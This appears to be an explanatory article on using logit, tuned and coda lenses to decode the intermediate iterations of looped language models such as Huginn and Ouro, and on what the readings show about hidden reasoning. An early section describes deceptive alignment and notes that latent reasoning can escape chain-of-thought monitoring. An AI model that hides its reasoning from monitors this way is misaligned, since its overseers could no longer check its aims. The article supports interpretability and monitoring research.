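# Reading the iterations of looped language models with the logit lens and tuned lens

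## Looped language models and the question of hidden reasoning steps

A looped language model runs the same group of layers several times before producing each token, while an ordinary language model runs every layer once. These repeated passes, or iterations, add computation without adding text, and each produces an intermediate state that researchers can try to translate into words. Since 2025, several groups have done this to find out whether looped models work through problems in steps, with each result leading to the next, without writing the steps down.

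### Layers, hidden states and written reasoning

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, a model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which a stack of layers then rewrites. In the transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Researchers call the vector at one position after a given layer a hidden state. Hidden states are not text, so after the last layer an output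 head, consisting of a normalisation step and a large matrix, turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Later layers build on earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many operations can depend on one another within a single token. Models usually get past this limit by writing out a chain of thought. For example, a model working out 17 × 4 + 5 first writes that 17 × 4 is 68. The 68 is then part of the input for the next run, so the addition can start from it. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, likens these notes to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem.

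Looping also gets past the limit, and it needs no notes. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic scheme with three functions. P turns the input into a first hidden state h₀, a core F with one fixed set of weights updates that state R times (hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ)), and G turns the last state into a prediction. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, Raschka works through a simple recent case, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends its hidden states through the same 22 layers twice. That makes 44 layer applications, and the 23rd reuses the weights of layer 1. The model stores about half the layer weights of an ordinary 44-layer model but does roughly as much arithmetic for each token.

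AI safety researchers worry about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under supervision while pursuing some other aim. They can look for signs of such planning in the model's written chain of thought, but Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that this check cannot detect reasoning that never becomes text. The concern now extends to released models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) presents an open model that runs its middle layers three times per token. On a research variant with an adjustable number of passes, the lab measured the time horizon without written reasoning, which is roughly the length of task the model can manage that way. It rose from 16 seconds at one pass to 37 seconds at three. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model also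 uses looping. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of its computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", and Raschka stresses that the company has not confirmed the looping.

### Huginn

Much of the work on reading iterations concerns two openly released models, Huginn and Ouro. They differ in ways that affect what researchers can expect to find in their hidden states.

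Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built Huginn-3.5B in three parts. Two layers, the prelude, run once and encode the prompt. Four more layers form the loop; the literature calls them blocks and labels them R1 to R4. Another two layers, the coda, run once at the end and feed the output head. With x for the prompt, e for its encoded form and s for the hidden states in the loop, the whole computation is:

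- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random noise
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to r
- prediction = C(sᵣ)

This design is unusual because the loop starts from random numbers and takes in the encoded prompt e at every iteration. Researchers call this second feature input injection. The model joins the 5,280 numbers of the current state to the 5,280 numbers of e, and a matrix compresses the pair back to 5,280 before R1 runs.

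Geiping and colleagues explain the choice to supply the prompt at every step by analogy with gradient descent, a standard method for minimising a function in small repeated steps. Gradient descent can start from a random point, but every step must use the data, because the data define the function being minimised. If the prompt entered only at the start, the loop's result would depend on its starting state. When the prompt enters at every step, training can push the loop towards the same end state from any starting point.

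During training, the team drew the number of iterations for each step at random from a distribution with a mean of 32, in which most draws fell below the mean and a few went far above it. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, applied only to the prediction after the coda, and the corrections ran back through at most the last eight iterations. This procedure did not require any intermediate state to spell out a word. But because the number of iterations varied, the coda had to decode the state after R4 at different iterations, such as iteration 20 in one training step and iteration 35 in another. It never had to decode the states after R1, R2 or R3.

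Geiping and colleagues tested the model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. With one iteration it scored zero, even though it was allowed to write out its reasoning. With 32 iterations it solved between 35 and 42 per cent, depending on how strictly the scorer matched the answer format. The model almost never ran with a single iteration in training, so part of the gap may come from stopping the computation early. The scores alone don't show whether the model reasons in steps over the other 31 iterations.

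### Ouro

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro, a simpler design that loops every layer, with no prelude or coda. The token vectors enter a stack of layers (24 in the 1.4-billion-parameter version, 48 in the 2.6-billion one), and the stack's output becomes its next input, for four passes in total. The first phase of training used eight iterations, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated, so the team cut the number to four.

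Ouro receives the prompt only once, so after the first iteration it has access to the prompt only through what the hidden states have kept. Olszowiec and colleagues call this a carry loop and Huginn's arrangement a re-read loop. In *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained matched 730-million-parameter models with and without input injection. In models with a prelude and coda, injection raised the score on BBH-CoT, a collection of reasoning tasks with worked examples in the prompt, by 6.6 points and lowered the score on the MATH500 competition problems by 3.6. Their explanation, that injection helps later iterations retain the prompt, fits the gain better than the loss. Starting from random noise brought no consistent benefit.

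Ouro's training also differs from Huginn's in where it applies the loss. At the end of each iteration the output head makes a next-token prediction, and all four predictions count towards the loss. This is per-loop supervision, and it makes Ouro's intermediate states far easier to read. A small extra component, the exit gate, sets the weights. After each iteration t it outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there, and the weight of iteration t is the probability of stopping at t and not before:

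p(t) = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

The last iteration gets the remaining weight. If the gate gives 0.5 each time, the four weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. Without a correction, the gate tends to shift all the weight to the final iteration, because iterations that receive more training improve more and so get still more weight. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that rewards spreading the weight, so the end of every iteration still receives some training.

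| | Huginn-3.5B | Ouro-2.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in one hidden state | 5,280 | 2,048 |
| Vocabulary | 65,536 tokens | 49,152 tokens |
| Training text | 0.8 trillion tokens | 7.7 trillion tokens |
| Distinct layers | 8 | 48 |
| Distinct layers inside the loop | 4 | 48 |
| Iterations in training | random, mean 32 | 8 at first, then 4 |
| Where the loss applies | after the coda | at every loop end |

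### Counting the unrolled layers

To compare a looped model with an ordinary one, researchers unroll the loop, treating each repeat of a layer as a separate layer and numbering the layers in order. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for Huginn. With r iterations, the model has 2 + 4r + 2 layer applications, which gives 68 at the 16 iterations used in their experiments and 132 at 32 iterations.

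The same arithmetic gives the position of any single block. Block Rⱼ in iteration k comes after the two prelude layers and k − 1 complete iterations, so it is number 2 + 4(k − 1) + j. Block R3 of iteration 6 is therefore number 2 + 20 + 3 = 25. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, count from zero and would call it block 24, so the same block can have different numbers in plots from different papers.

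Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer applications, and its iterations end at applications 48, 96, 144 and 192. One Ouro iteration applies as many layers as twelve Huginn iterations, so a claim about "one step per iteration" means something quite different for each model.

### Three accounts of what the iterations do

Suppose a looped model must answer 2 × 3 + 1 with a single token and no written working. The intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. What should the hidden states look like as the model computes the answer?

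If the model has a latent chain of thought, the 6 appears at one iteration and the 7 at a later one, and the model computes the 7 from the 6. Lu and colleagues test whether the numbers appear in this order. After each iteration, they decode the hidden state with a lens, which translates it into vocabulary scores, and record the rank of each token, where rank 1 is the highest score. If there is a latent chain of thought, the rank of 6 should fall towards 1 first, and the rank of 7 should follow after a delay. But the numbers could appear in this order without the model computing the 7 from the 6, so testing for that requires an experiment that changes the 6 and checks whether the answer changes with it.

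Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, use a stricter form of the prediction. Their small models must follow a chain of links from node to node, and the correct node after every hop is known in advance. Each iteration should add a fixed number of hops if the loop runs a step-by-step algorithm, but the hops need not line up with the iterations if it merely imitates a deeper ordinary network. The stepwise case is possible in theory, since Saunshi and colleagues proved in 2025 that a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of written reasoning in m iterations. Le and colleagues caution that the construction also uses m extra token positions, wider hidden states and additional attention heads. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may settle on different ones.

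On the refinement account, the model forms an early guess at the final answer and sharpens it over further iterations, without computing 6 as an intermediate step. *Solve the Loop* (2026) describes a model that can "refine its latent prediction before committing to an output". A lens would show the rank of 7 improving smoothly and no particular pattern in the rank of 6. Ordinary transformers often show this pattern, and Lu and colleagues say that finding it in Huginn would be strong evidence against a latent chain of thought.

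Some general findings favour refinement. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, found that in many looped models the output of each layer in the loop converges to its own fixed point, so later iterations follow nearly the same path. Olszowiec and colleagues found that in six of eight models, including all four Ouro models, the first iteration already settles the top choice for 76 to 89 per cent of the tokens in an answer, compared with only a third in Huginn. Neither finding is decisive, because a step-by-step procedure also stops changing once it has finished, and most tokens in an answer are easy, so an average over all of them can hide the few where a calculation takes place. Huginn's states also do not always converge. In a word problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette", Geiping and colleagues saw the state of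 the token "3" fall into an orbit.

The remaining possibility is parallel computation, in which the loop works on several things at once. It might compute the 6 and the 7 side by side, or keep a few candidate answers and eventually settle on one. Geiping and colleagues hoped for something like this when they wrote of exploring "multiple directions simultaneously, instead of linear thinking". A lens could well show the 6, but the 6 and the 7 would appear in no reliable order. The parallel account is hard to test because a stepwise computation read through a poor lens might look the same.

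Authors sometimes combine these accounts. Zhu and colleagues, for example, describe Ouro's hidden states as "a latent chain of thought that progressively refines the representation", which joins the first account to the second. Even if no sequence appears across iterations, the model may still compute in steps. Forty-eight layers are enough for an ordinary model to multiply and then add, so Ouro could compute the 6 in the middle of its first iteration and show only the 7 at the end. A reading taken once per iteration would miss that chain.

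## How a hidden state is turned into words

If a looped model computes a 6 and then a 7, its hidden states at those two points must differ. But no single number in a hidden state stands for a digit or a word, so the lenses that researchers have used on looped models all end by applying the output head to turn the state into a word. The lenses differ in what they do to the state before this step, which can change the resulting word.

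### The logit lens

The simplest lens sends an intermediate state straight to the output head, as if the model had no layers left to run:

1. Normalise the state. Huginn divides every number by the root mean square of the whole list, then multiplies by weights learned in training.
2. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix, W, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of its vector with the state: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products.
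3. Sort the tokens by score to get their ranks, or turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total.

With s for the hidden state and z for the list of scores, Lu and colleagues write the first two steps for Huginn as:

z = RMSNorm(s) × W

Suppose a made-up model has two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary. Its hidden state is (0.2, 2.0), and we leave out the normalisation.

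| Token | Unembedding vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | (1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| "7" | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.85 |
| "the" | (−1, −1) | −2.2 | 0.01 |

The lens gives "7" a probability of about 0.85. Dividing the state by its root mean square first would lower this to 0.75 without changing the ranking of the tokens.

Why should a half-finished state produce sensible words at all? In most transformers a layer adds its output to the state it receives and does not replace it. The final state is therefore the state hₖ at layer k plus everything that the remaining layers add:

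final state = hₖ + Fₖ(hₖ) + Fₖ₊₁(hₖ₊₁) + …

The logit lens decodes the current hidden state directly, leaving out the updates that later layers would add. If those updates are small, or mostly strengthen what is already there, the reading is close to the final prediction. Huginn doesn't follow this additive pattern at the start of each iteration, because its input injection mixes the old state with the prompt instead of adding to the state.

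The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. GPT-2 uses a single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vectors back into token scores. nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the vectors from the 48 layers in between. The first readings were often nonsense or rough guesses at the right part of speech, and later ones moved gradually towards the final prediction. After "model with 175", for example, an early reading was "million", but the final prediction was a comma. Under the refinement account, a looped model should show the same gradual sharpening.

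nostalgebraist also saw how the method could have failed. A model could do the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the vector at every layer. It would lose no information, yet the dictionary would stop working on the layers in between. Two features of GPT-2 make this unlikely. Since each layer adds to the old state, the easiest thing for it to do is to leave the coordinates alone. And training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

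In the toy model, suppose the layer that produced (0.2, 2.0) stores its numbers in the opposite order from the one the output head uses. A map that swaps the two axes turns the state into (2.0, 0.2), and the head then gives "6" a probability of 0.85 and "7" only 0.14. Whether the reading with or without the swap is right depends on how the rest of the model uses the two numbers, and can't be determined from the numbers alone.

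### The tuned lens

The logit lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but much worse on several later models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top token was often the input token at that position.

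Even where the readings looked plausible, they leaned towards certain tokens. To measure this, the team used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares a probability distribution q with a reference distribution p:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over all tokens v

The result is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows when q gives little probability to tokens that are likely under p. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the toy model's final output gives "7" a probability of 0.85 and a lens gives that probability to "6" instead, the divergence is about 1.8 bits.

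Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over a large body of text. An unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the final layer, but for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. The average outputs of two Pythia models, one 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. Because of this bias, a token's steady climb towards rank 1 from layer to layer could mean that the model is computing the answer, or only that the lens's bias shrinks near the output.

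The team traced the trouble to two causes and added a correction for each. Later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and the logit lens leaves it out, so the new lens adds a constant vector b. The directions in which hidden states vary also drift from layer to layer, often sharply at the last one, so the lens multiplies the state by a matrix A. Together A and b make an affine map, which the paper calls a translator, and each layer k has its own:

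TunedLensₖ(h) = LogitLens(Aₖh + bₖ)

In the toy model, A is the matrix that swaps the axes and b is zero.

The team trained the lens without changing the language model. They ran the model on text, computed the lens reading at every layer and position, and adjusted A and b to minimize the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the reading. Every map started as the identity, so the tuned lens began as a logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, or about 65 million tokens in total. The target was the model's own output rather than the correct next word, so training did not reward the lens for learning facts that the model had missed.

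The tuned lens was less biased than the logit lens and predicted the next token better at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the tuned lens relied on the same information as the model. They found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, and removing these from the model's own states tended to change the model's output disproportionately too. This is good evidence that the trained map does not just exploit accidental patterns, but the test covered only the model's prediction of the next token, not whether a tuned lens can also reveal an intermediate result, such as the 6 on the way to 7.

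### The coda lens

Another way to help the output head is to run some of the model's last layers before it. Belrose and colleagues describe a 2021 version of the logit lens in which nostalgebraist kept the final layer to try to make the method work on GPT-Neo, with only partial success. The idea suits Huginn better because training taught its two coda layers to process the loop's output after a varying number of iterations.

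Lu and colleagues introduced the coda lens for this purpose. It normalises the state, runs the two coda layers, normalises again and multiplies by the unembedding matrix:

z = RMSNorm(C(RMSNorm(s))) × W

Applying this to the state after R4, the last block of the loop, gives exactly the prediction Huginn would have made if it had stopped at that iteration. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) contrasts this with Ouro, which has no coda and where the logit lens at the end of an iteration already gives the model's own early prediction. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a general reason for reading the state at the end of each iteration in models without a coda: every iteration finishes with the same layers that produce the final output.

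The logit lens and the tuned lens each work on the vector at a single position, but the coda lens also takes in the states at all earlier positions because the coda contains attention. If the 6 is at the position of an operator in the middle of the sum, the coda can move it to the end of the prompt, and the lens will then show a 6 at a position where the loop had not yet put one.

### What each lens can get wrong

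An output head built for final states will miss content that the model stores in other coordinates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this the critical limitation of the logit lens. The lens can also miss a word that the model has access to elsewhere in the text. In one of nostalgebraist's tests, GPT-2 correctly repeated the rare word "plasma" from earlier in the passage, but the word came near the top of the ranking only in the last few layers. Before then, the model had not yet brought it to the position under study in a form that the lens could decode. If the lens does not show a 6, that is therefore weak evidence that a looped model never computed one.

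A tuned lens can err in the opposite direction, by showing an answer the model has not reached yet. Suppose the toy model always adds 1 in its later layers, and its state is now (2.0, 0.2), which stands for 6. The final output will be "7". The map is trained to match that output, so it learns to swap the axes and gives "7" at 0.85. The lens has then added the 1 before the model has. A researcher would see the final answer early and no trace of the 6, and would wrongly conclude that the model refines a guess instead of working in steps.

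Real cases are probably less extreme, because an affine map cannot carry out every calculation and a 6 in ordinary text does not always lead to a 7. But the risk follows from the training target. The *Tuned Lens* documentation describes the lens as replacing the model's last layers with an affine transformation, which means that it estimates their result. For this reason, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), a study of relational reasoning in ordinary transformers, used the logit lens. It examined how close each state already was to one from which the answer could be read directly, whereas a trained map would have shown what the state was going to become.

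The coda lens partly shares both problems. Its weights are fixed, and the state after any block except R4 is not the kind of input they were trained on. It also runs two full transformer layers, which can do more than an affine map and might complete a step that the loop left unfinished. On Huginn, the coda lens and the logit lens can give very different readings of the same state, depending on the block.

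All these lenses can show only single tokens, so no single reading can show a whole word that spans several. "Colosseum", for example, takes four tokens in one Llama model (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Studies of looped models favour one-digit arithmetic because an intermediate result such as 6 is a single token. But a model may also represent things that have no token at all, such as a partly worked-out relation between two quantities.

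The list of scores also doesn't show how the state is structured. In the toy model, the state (2.0, 2.0) gives "6" and "7" almost exactly half the probability each. Both numbers could be candidate answers, or the model could have computed both, with 6 as an intermediate result and 7 as the answer. The first case fits refinement and the second fits a calculation in steps or in parallel, but the lens gives the same reading for both.

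Finally, a reading shows that content is decodable, but the model may not use that content. A token ranked below the top can also matter most. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at the word "Tower". When a user copies this state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum, the model's answer changes from Rome to Paris. Only this intervention revealed that the third-ranked token was the better guide to the state's effect. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) likewise treats decodability in looped transformers as evidence about what a state represents, and requires a separate test for causal claims.

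### Tuned lenses for a repeated layer

In an ordinary model, each layer gets its own tuned map. In a looped model, a researcher must choose which repeats of a layer share a map. The options differ greatly in total number of entries, because each map's matrix A has as many rows and columns as the hidden state has numbers. A has 27.9 million entries for Huginn and 4.2 million for Ouro-2.6B.

| One map for each | Huginn, 32 iterations | Ouro-2.6B, 4 iterations |
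|---|---|---|
| layer application in the loop | 128 maps, 3.6 billion entries | 192 maps, 0.8 billion |
| distinct layer in the loop | 4 maps, 0.11 billion | 48 maps, 0.2 billion |
| iteration, read at its end | 32 maps, 0.9 billion | 4 maps, 0.02 billion |

A lens for Huginn with a separate map for every layer application would have slightly more parameters than Huginn itself. It would fit the final output most closely, but it would make the iterations harder to compare. If "6" ranks high at iteration 5 and "7" at iteration 6, the state may have changed, or the two maps may differ. Huginn can also run for more iterations than the researcher planned for, and the lens would have no map for the extra ones.

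Using one map per distinct layer removes this ambiguity. If the map for R3 is the same at every iteration, a change in its reading from one iteration to the next must come from the state. However, the map fits less well, because it has to approximate the effect of all the remaining computation, and the amount remaining differs between iterations. In a run of 32 iterations, R3 has 27 more iterations ahead of it at iteration 5 but only 12 at iteration 20.

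It is unclear how much worse a tuned lens would perform if it used one map for every iteration. Belrose and colleagues found that a map trained on one layer of an ordinary model usually performs only modestly worse on nearby layers. The drop was smaller where the hidden states of the two layers varied in similar ways. Repeats of one Huginn block may be even more alike than nearby layers, since Wang and Reid found that the maps of their Jacobian lens, which averages derivatives instead of training on outputs, were nearly identical from one iteration to another. But they compared maps that reached equally far ahead. A tuned lens maps every iteration to the final output, however far away that is, so their result does not show that one tuned map would be enough.

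The natural choice for Ouro is a separate map for each iteration, applied only to the state at the end of that iteration. Such a map would add little, because training already supervises the predictions made from those states, and it would miss any calculation that starts and finishes within one iteration.

Two studies have trained tuned lenses on models that loop over depth. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis et al., 2026) compared an ordinary 24-layer model with two looped models of the same unrolled depth. One repeated four layers six times, and the other repeated four layers four times between a prelude and a coda of four layers each. The team trained an affine map for each layer on held-out web text and read out answers to small puzzles, such as "a=3, b=8, c=a, d=b, c=?", at every depth. Accuracy levelled off at an earlier layer in the ordinary model than in the looped ones.

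A follow-up by Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, covered models of up to 3 billion parameters. It used the first option in the table, a separate map for every repeat of a layer. The largest looped model had 28 distinct layers and ran eight middle layers twice, for a total of 36 layer applications.

Neither study looked for intermediate results. The first used the lens to measure when the final answer becomes available. A tuned lens is well suited to this because it is trained to predict the model's final output. The finding that looped models rely more on their late layers fits the refinement account and the stepwise account equally well.

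No published tuned lens for Huginn or Ouro seems to exist. Wang and Reid reported in September 2026 that earlier work had decoded these models' states with the logit and coda lenses, which use the models' own fixed weights. Researchers therefore know about the words in these models' iterations only through lenses that were not trained to predict the final output from intermediate states.

Before the work on looped models, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied the tuned lens to Mamba and RWKV, recurrent networks that carry a compressed memory from one token to the next. Because these networks repeat along the text and not in depth, each layer runs only once per token, and the question of shared maps did not arise. The tuned lens again beat the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. This shows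 that the method does not depend on attention. It does need layers that add to the state they receive, a condition that Huginn breaks between iterations.

Paulo and colleagues also found that the earliest layers of Mamba decoded to the input tokens. They attribute this to Mamba using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. That cannot be the full explanation, because GPT-2 does the same, and nostalgebraist found that its early layers rarely looked like the input. Whatever the cause, the effect could mislead a study of arithmetic. If the prompt is 2 × 3 + 1, a "3" decoded from an early layer may just be copied from the prompt, but a "6" cannot be, because the prompt doesn't contain one.

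The choice of training text also matters, and material that resembles the states under study does not guarantee a better lens. CODI is a model that reasons through a few hidden vectors instead of written steps. A LessWrong post on CODI reports that, surprisingly, maps trained on those vectors did worse than maps trained on ordinary text (*latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on codi*).

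### Choosing a token position

Each position in the prompt has its own hidden state, but Lu and colleagues read only the last one, because the model's next token is predicted from it. This works for following the final answer, but an intermediate result may first appear at another position. In one of their problems, (9 + 8) * 2, the closing bracket is the first position whose hidden state can depend on all of (9 + 8), so the model may compute 17 there. If attention copies the 17 to the last position some layers later, a lens at that position would show it late. Attention may instead copy only the information needed for the multiplication, and then the lens might never show the 17.

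Reading at the bracket also has a drawback. The output head there predicts the next token, the multiplication sign, so operators will tend to rank highest even if the state also holds the 17. A tuned lens could make this worse, since its training would push the reading towards the same operator.

The alternative is to read every position at every iteration, as *Beyond the Training Horizon* does for small looped transformers on tasks made of chained steps. It also warns that one iteration, which updates all positions at once, need not correspond to one step of the task. For Huginn, 32 iterations would give 128 readings per token, or 2,560 for a 20-token prompt. If the prompt is an arithmetic problem, many digits are likely to rank high in many of these readings, so a high rank for "6" in one of them means little unless the researcher chose that reading in advance or checked that digits unrelated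 to the problem rank lower.

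## Why the reading changes from block to block

If Huginn works through a problem in steps, those steps should be visible through a lens applied across the unrolled layers. An early study that looked for them found that whether a state decoded to a number at all depended on which of the four blocks had just run and which lens was used.

### One hundred arithmetic questions

Lu and colleagues first tested whether Huginn shows the gradual sharpening seen in GPT-2 with the logit lens. They took 100 questions from a set of 2,000 that the GPT-3 team had used. Each question combines three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) * 2. They used a system message and four solved examples to prompt the model to return only the final answer, which discouraged it from writing out its working.

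The team ran the model once per question, with 16 iterations. After each layer application, they decoded the state at the last token position with both lenses and recorded the rank of the token that the model finally predicted. That token is often wrong, since Huginn answers only 19 per cent of the full set correctly, but wrong predictions are just as useful for testing how a prediction forms.

The prediction's average rank swung up and down once per iteration, so widely that it had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale. It would have fallen smoothly if the prediction had formed gradually. Under the logit lens, the rank was low after most blocks and rose sharply after R4. The coda lens gave the reverse pattern, with the rank dropping after R4 and staying high after the other blocks.

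A few bad cases can distort an average rank. One question with a rank of 30,000 adds 300 to the average over 100 questions. The team's second measure is less sensitive to such cases. They counted how many of the top five tokens in each reading could begin a whole number, such as "5" or a minus sign. Under the logit lens, a large share of the tokens from R1, R2 and R3 could, but almost none from R4. Under the coda lens, nearly all the tokens from R4 could, but almost none from R1 or R2. The failure therefore affects nearly all the questions.

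### One state read both ways

Lu and colleagues also list the top five tokens for three of the questions. These are the readings for the third one at iteration 16:

| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
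| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

The two readings in each row come from the same hidden state. After R4, the logit lens gives words and fragments unrelated to arithmetic, while the coda lens gives five digits. So the state at R4 still contains the numbers, but in a form that the output head can't read until the coda has processed it. The pattern is reversed after R1, where the logit lens gives digits and the coda lens gives words about answering.

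The table supports the claim that different blocks store information in different forms, which is weaker than Lu and colleagues' conclusion that different blocks encode distinct information. The blocks may well differ in some of what they store too, but a change in the decoded words can't establish that when a second lens decodes digits from the "unreadable" state.

R3 is the only block that both lenses can read fairly well. At iteration 16, each lens gives 15 top tokens after R3 across the three printed questions, and 13 of them can begin a number. At iteration 8, the count was already 12 with the logit lens but only 6 with the coda lens, so a lens can work better on the same block at a later iteration.

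The logit lens also seems to show that the prediction will be a number more reliably than it shows which number. At iteration 16, the coda lens after R4 gives the model's prediction, which is "6" for this question. The logit lens ranks "6" third after R2 and fourth after R3, behind "5" and "3". If the tables list the three questions in the same order throughout, the top logit-lens token after R3 differs from the prediction in all three.

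At iteration 1 the readings barely depend on the question. The logit lens gives the same tabs, spaces and formatting marks for all three questions after each of R1, R2 and R3. After R4 it gives words such as "heavier", "colleges" and "coloured". The coda lens after R4 ranks a minus sign first, followed by "Question", "Your" and "Answer". The minus sign may come from the prompt, because three of its four solved examples have negative answers. The mismatch between R4 and the output head is therefore already present at iteration 1, before the state carries much visible information about the question.

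BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer* (von Busch, 2026), a write-up of a 30-hour research sprint, reports part of the same pattern. Von Busch arrived at the coda lens without knowing of the earlier work. On a word problem about a bakery's sales, the coda lens decoded tokens such as "adding", and their probability rose sharply at the last looped block. But von Busch found the plain logit lens generally uninterpretable, whereas Lu and colleagues got digits from it after three of the four blocks. The project covered only a few prompts, so it supports the finding about the coda lens more than it counts against Lu and colleagues' result with the logit lens.

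### What comes after R4

Lu and colleagues suggest that R4's behaviour may arise because its output has two uses. It goes back to R1 for the next iteration, and to the coda after the last one. A state that must suit both might look unlike the states after the other blocks.

Feeding both the next iteration and the model's output isn't enough to make a state unreadable, though. The last layer of Ouro's loop also feeds both, and Ouro's states are easiest to read there. Ouro's output head takes the state directly, but Huginn has two more layers between the loop and the head, so R4 can leave the state in a form that only those layers can decode.

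The coda's training explains the coda lens results well. Geiping and colleagues trained the coda only on states from R4, so applying it to R1 gives it unfamiliar states at every position, including the earlier positions it attends to. If this explanation is right, the partial success on R3 would mean that R3's states come to resemble R4's, but the team did not measure the similarity.

It is harder to explain why the logit lens finds digits after R1, R2 and R3, because training never connected the output head to those blocks either. The digits may come from the prompt. Huginn uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score them at the end, and it feeds the encoded prompt back in just before R1. Digits from the question could remain in a form that the output head can decode until R4 converts the state for the coda. The shared matrix can't be the whole explanation, as GPT-2 showed.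 A simple check is whether the decoded digits follow the numbers in the question or the model's answer.

### Layers that settle in different places

Another explanation comes from Blayney and colleagues' study of loops that converge, meaning that another full iteration no longer changes the state. They point out that the state can still change a great deal within the iteration.

A loop with two layers and a single number as its state shows how. The first layer adds 4, which stands for the prompt, and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the state develops like this:

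| | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| After layer 2 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4 |

Each row settles smoothly, but in unrolled order the numbers are 4, 2, 6, 3, 7, 3.5, 7.5, 3.75, and the zigzag never stops. Someone who plotted only that sequence might think the loop was unstable.

The proof for a real model is short. Suppose x is a state that returns to itself after Huginn's four blocks, with the prompt held fixed:

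R4(R3(R2(R1(x)))) = x

Call the state after the first block y = R1(x), and apply R1 to both sides:

R1(R4(R3(R2(y)))) = y

So y also returns to itself after one full loop starting from R2. The same argument applies to the states after R2 and R3. Each block therefore has its own fixed point, and the four points need not be close together. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point.

To see whether trained models behave this way, they ran four on 256 GSM8K problems. They treated the state after 128 iterations as an approximate fixed point and measured each layer's distance from it at earlier iterations. Huginn, Parcae (a looped model with a prelude and coda) and a version of Llama that other researchers had converted into a looped model all settled quickly, but Ouro-1.4B kept drifting. They also proved that once a layer's state stops changing between iterations, its attention pattern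 must stop changing too.

The orbits that Geiping and colleagues had seen in Huginn turned out to be rare. About 0.02 per cent of tokens in the GSM8K test set failed to reach a fixed point with no system prompt, and 0.14 per cent failed with the long system prompt from the original orbit plots. The team set the detection thresholds by eye, so these figures are rough, but the behaviour stayed rare under other settings.

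Whether a loop settles depends partly on how much of the old state survives each iteration. In the two-layer example, each iteration keeps half of it. If it kept all of it and still added a fixed amount, the number would grow forever. For models that do not normalise the state between layers, the team writes the update as:

next state = A × old state + B × encoded prompt + non-linear terms

If we ignore the non-linear terms, the loop converges only if the spectral radius of A is below 1, meaning that repeatedly multiplying any state by A shrinks it towards zero. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, which leaves every state unchanged, so the condition fails. However, Huginn and Ouro normalise their states, so the condition does not strictly apply to them.

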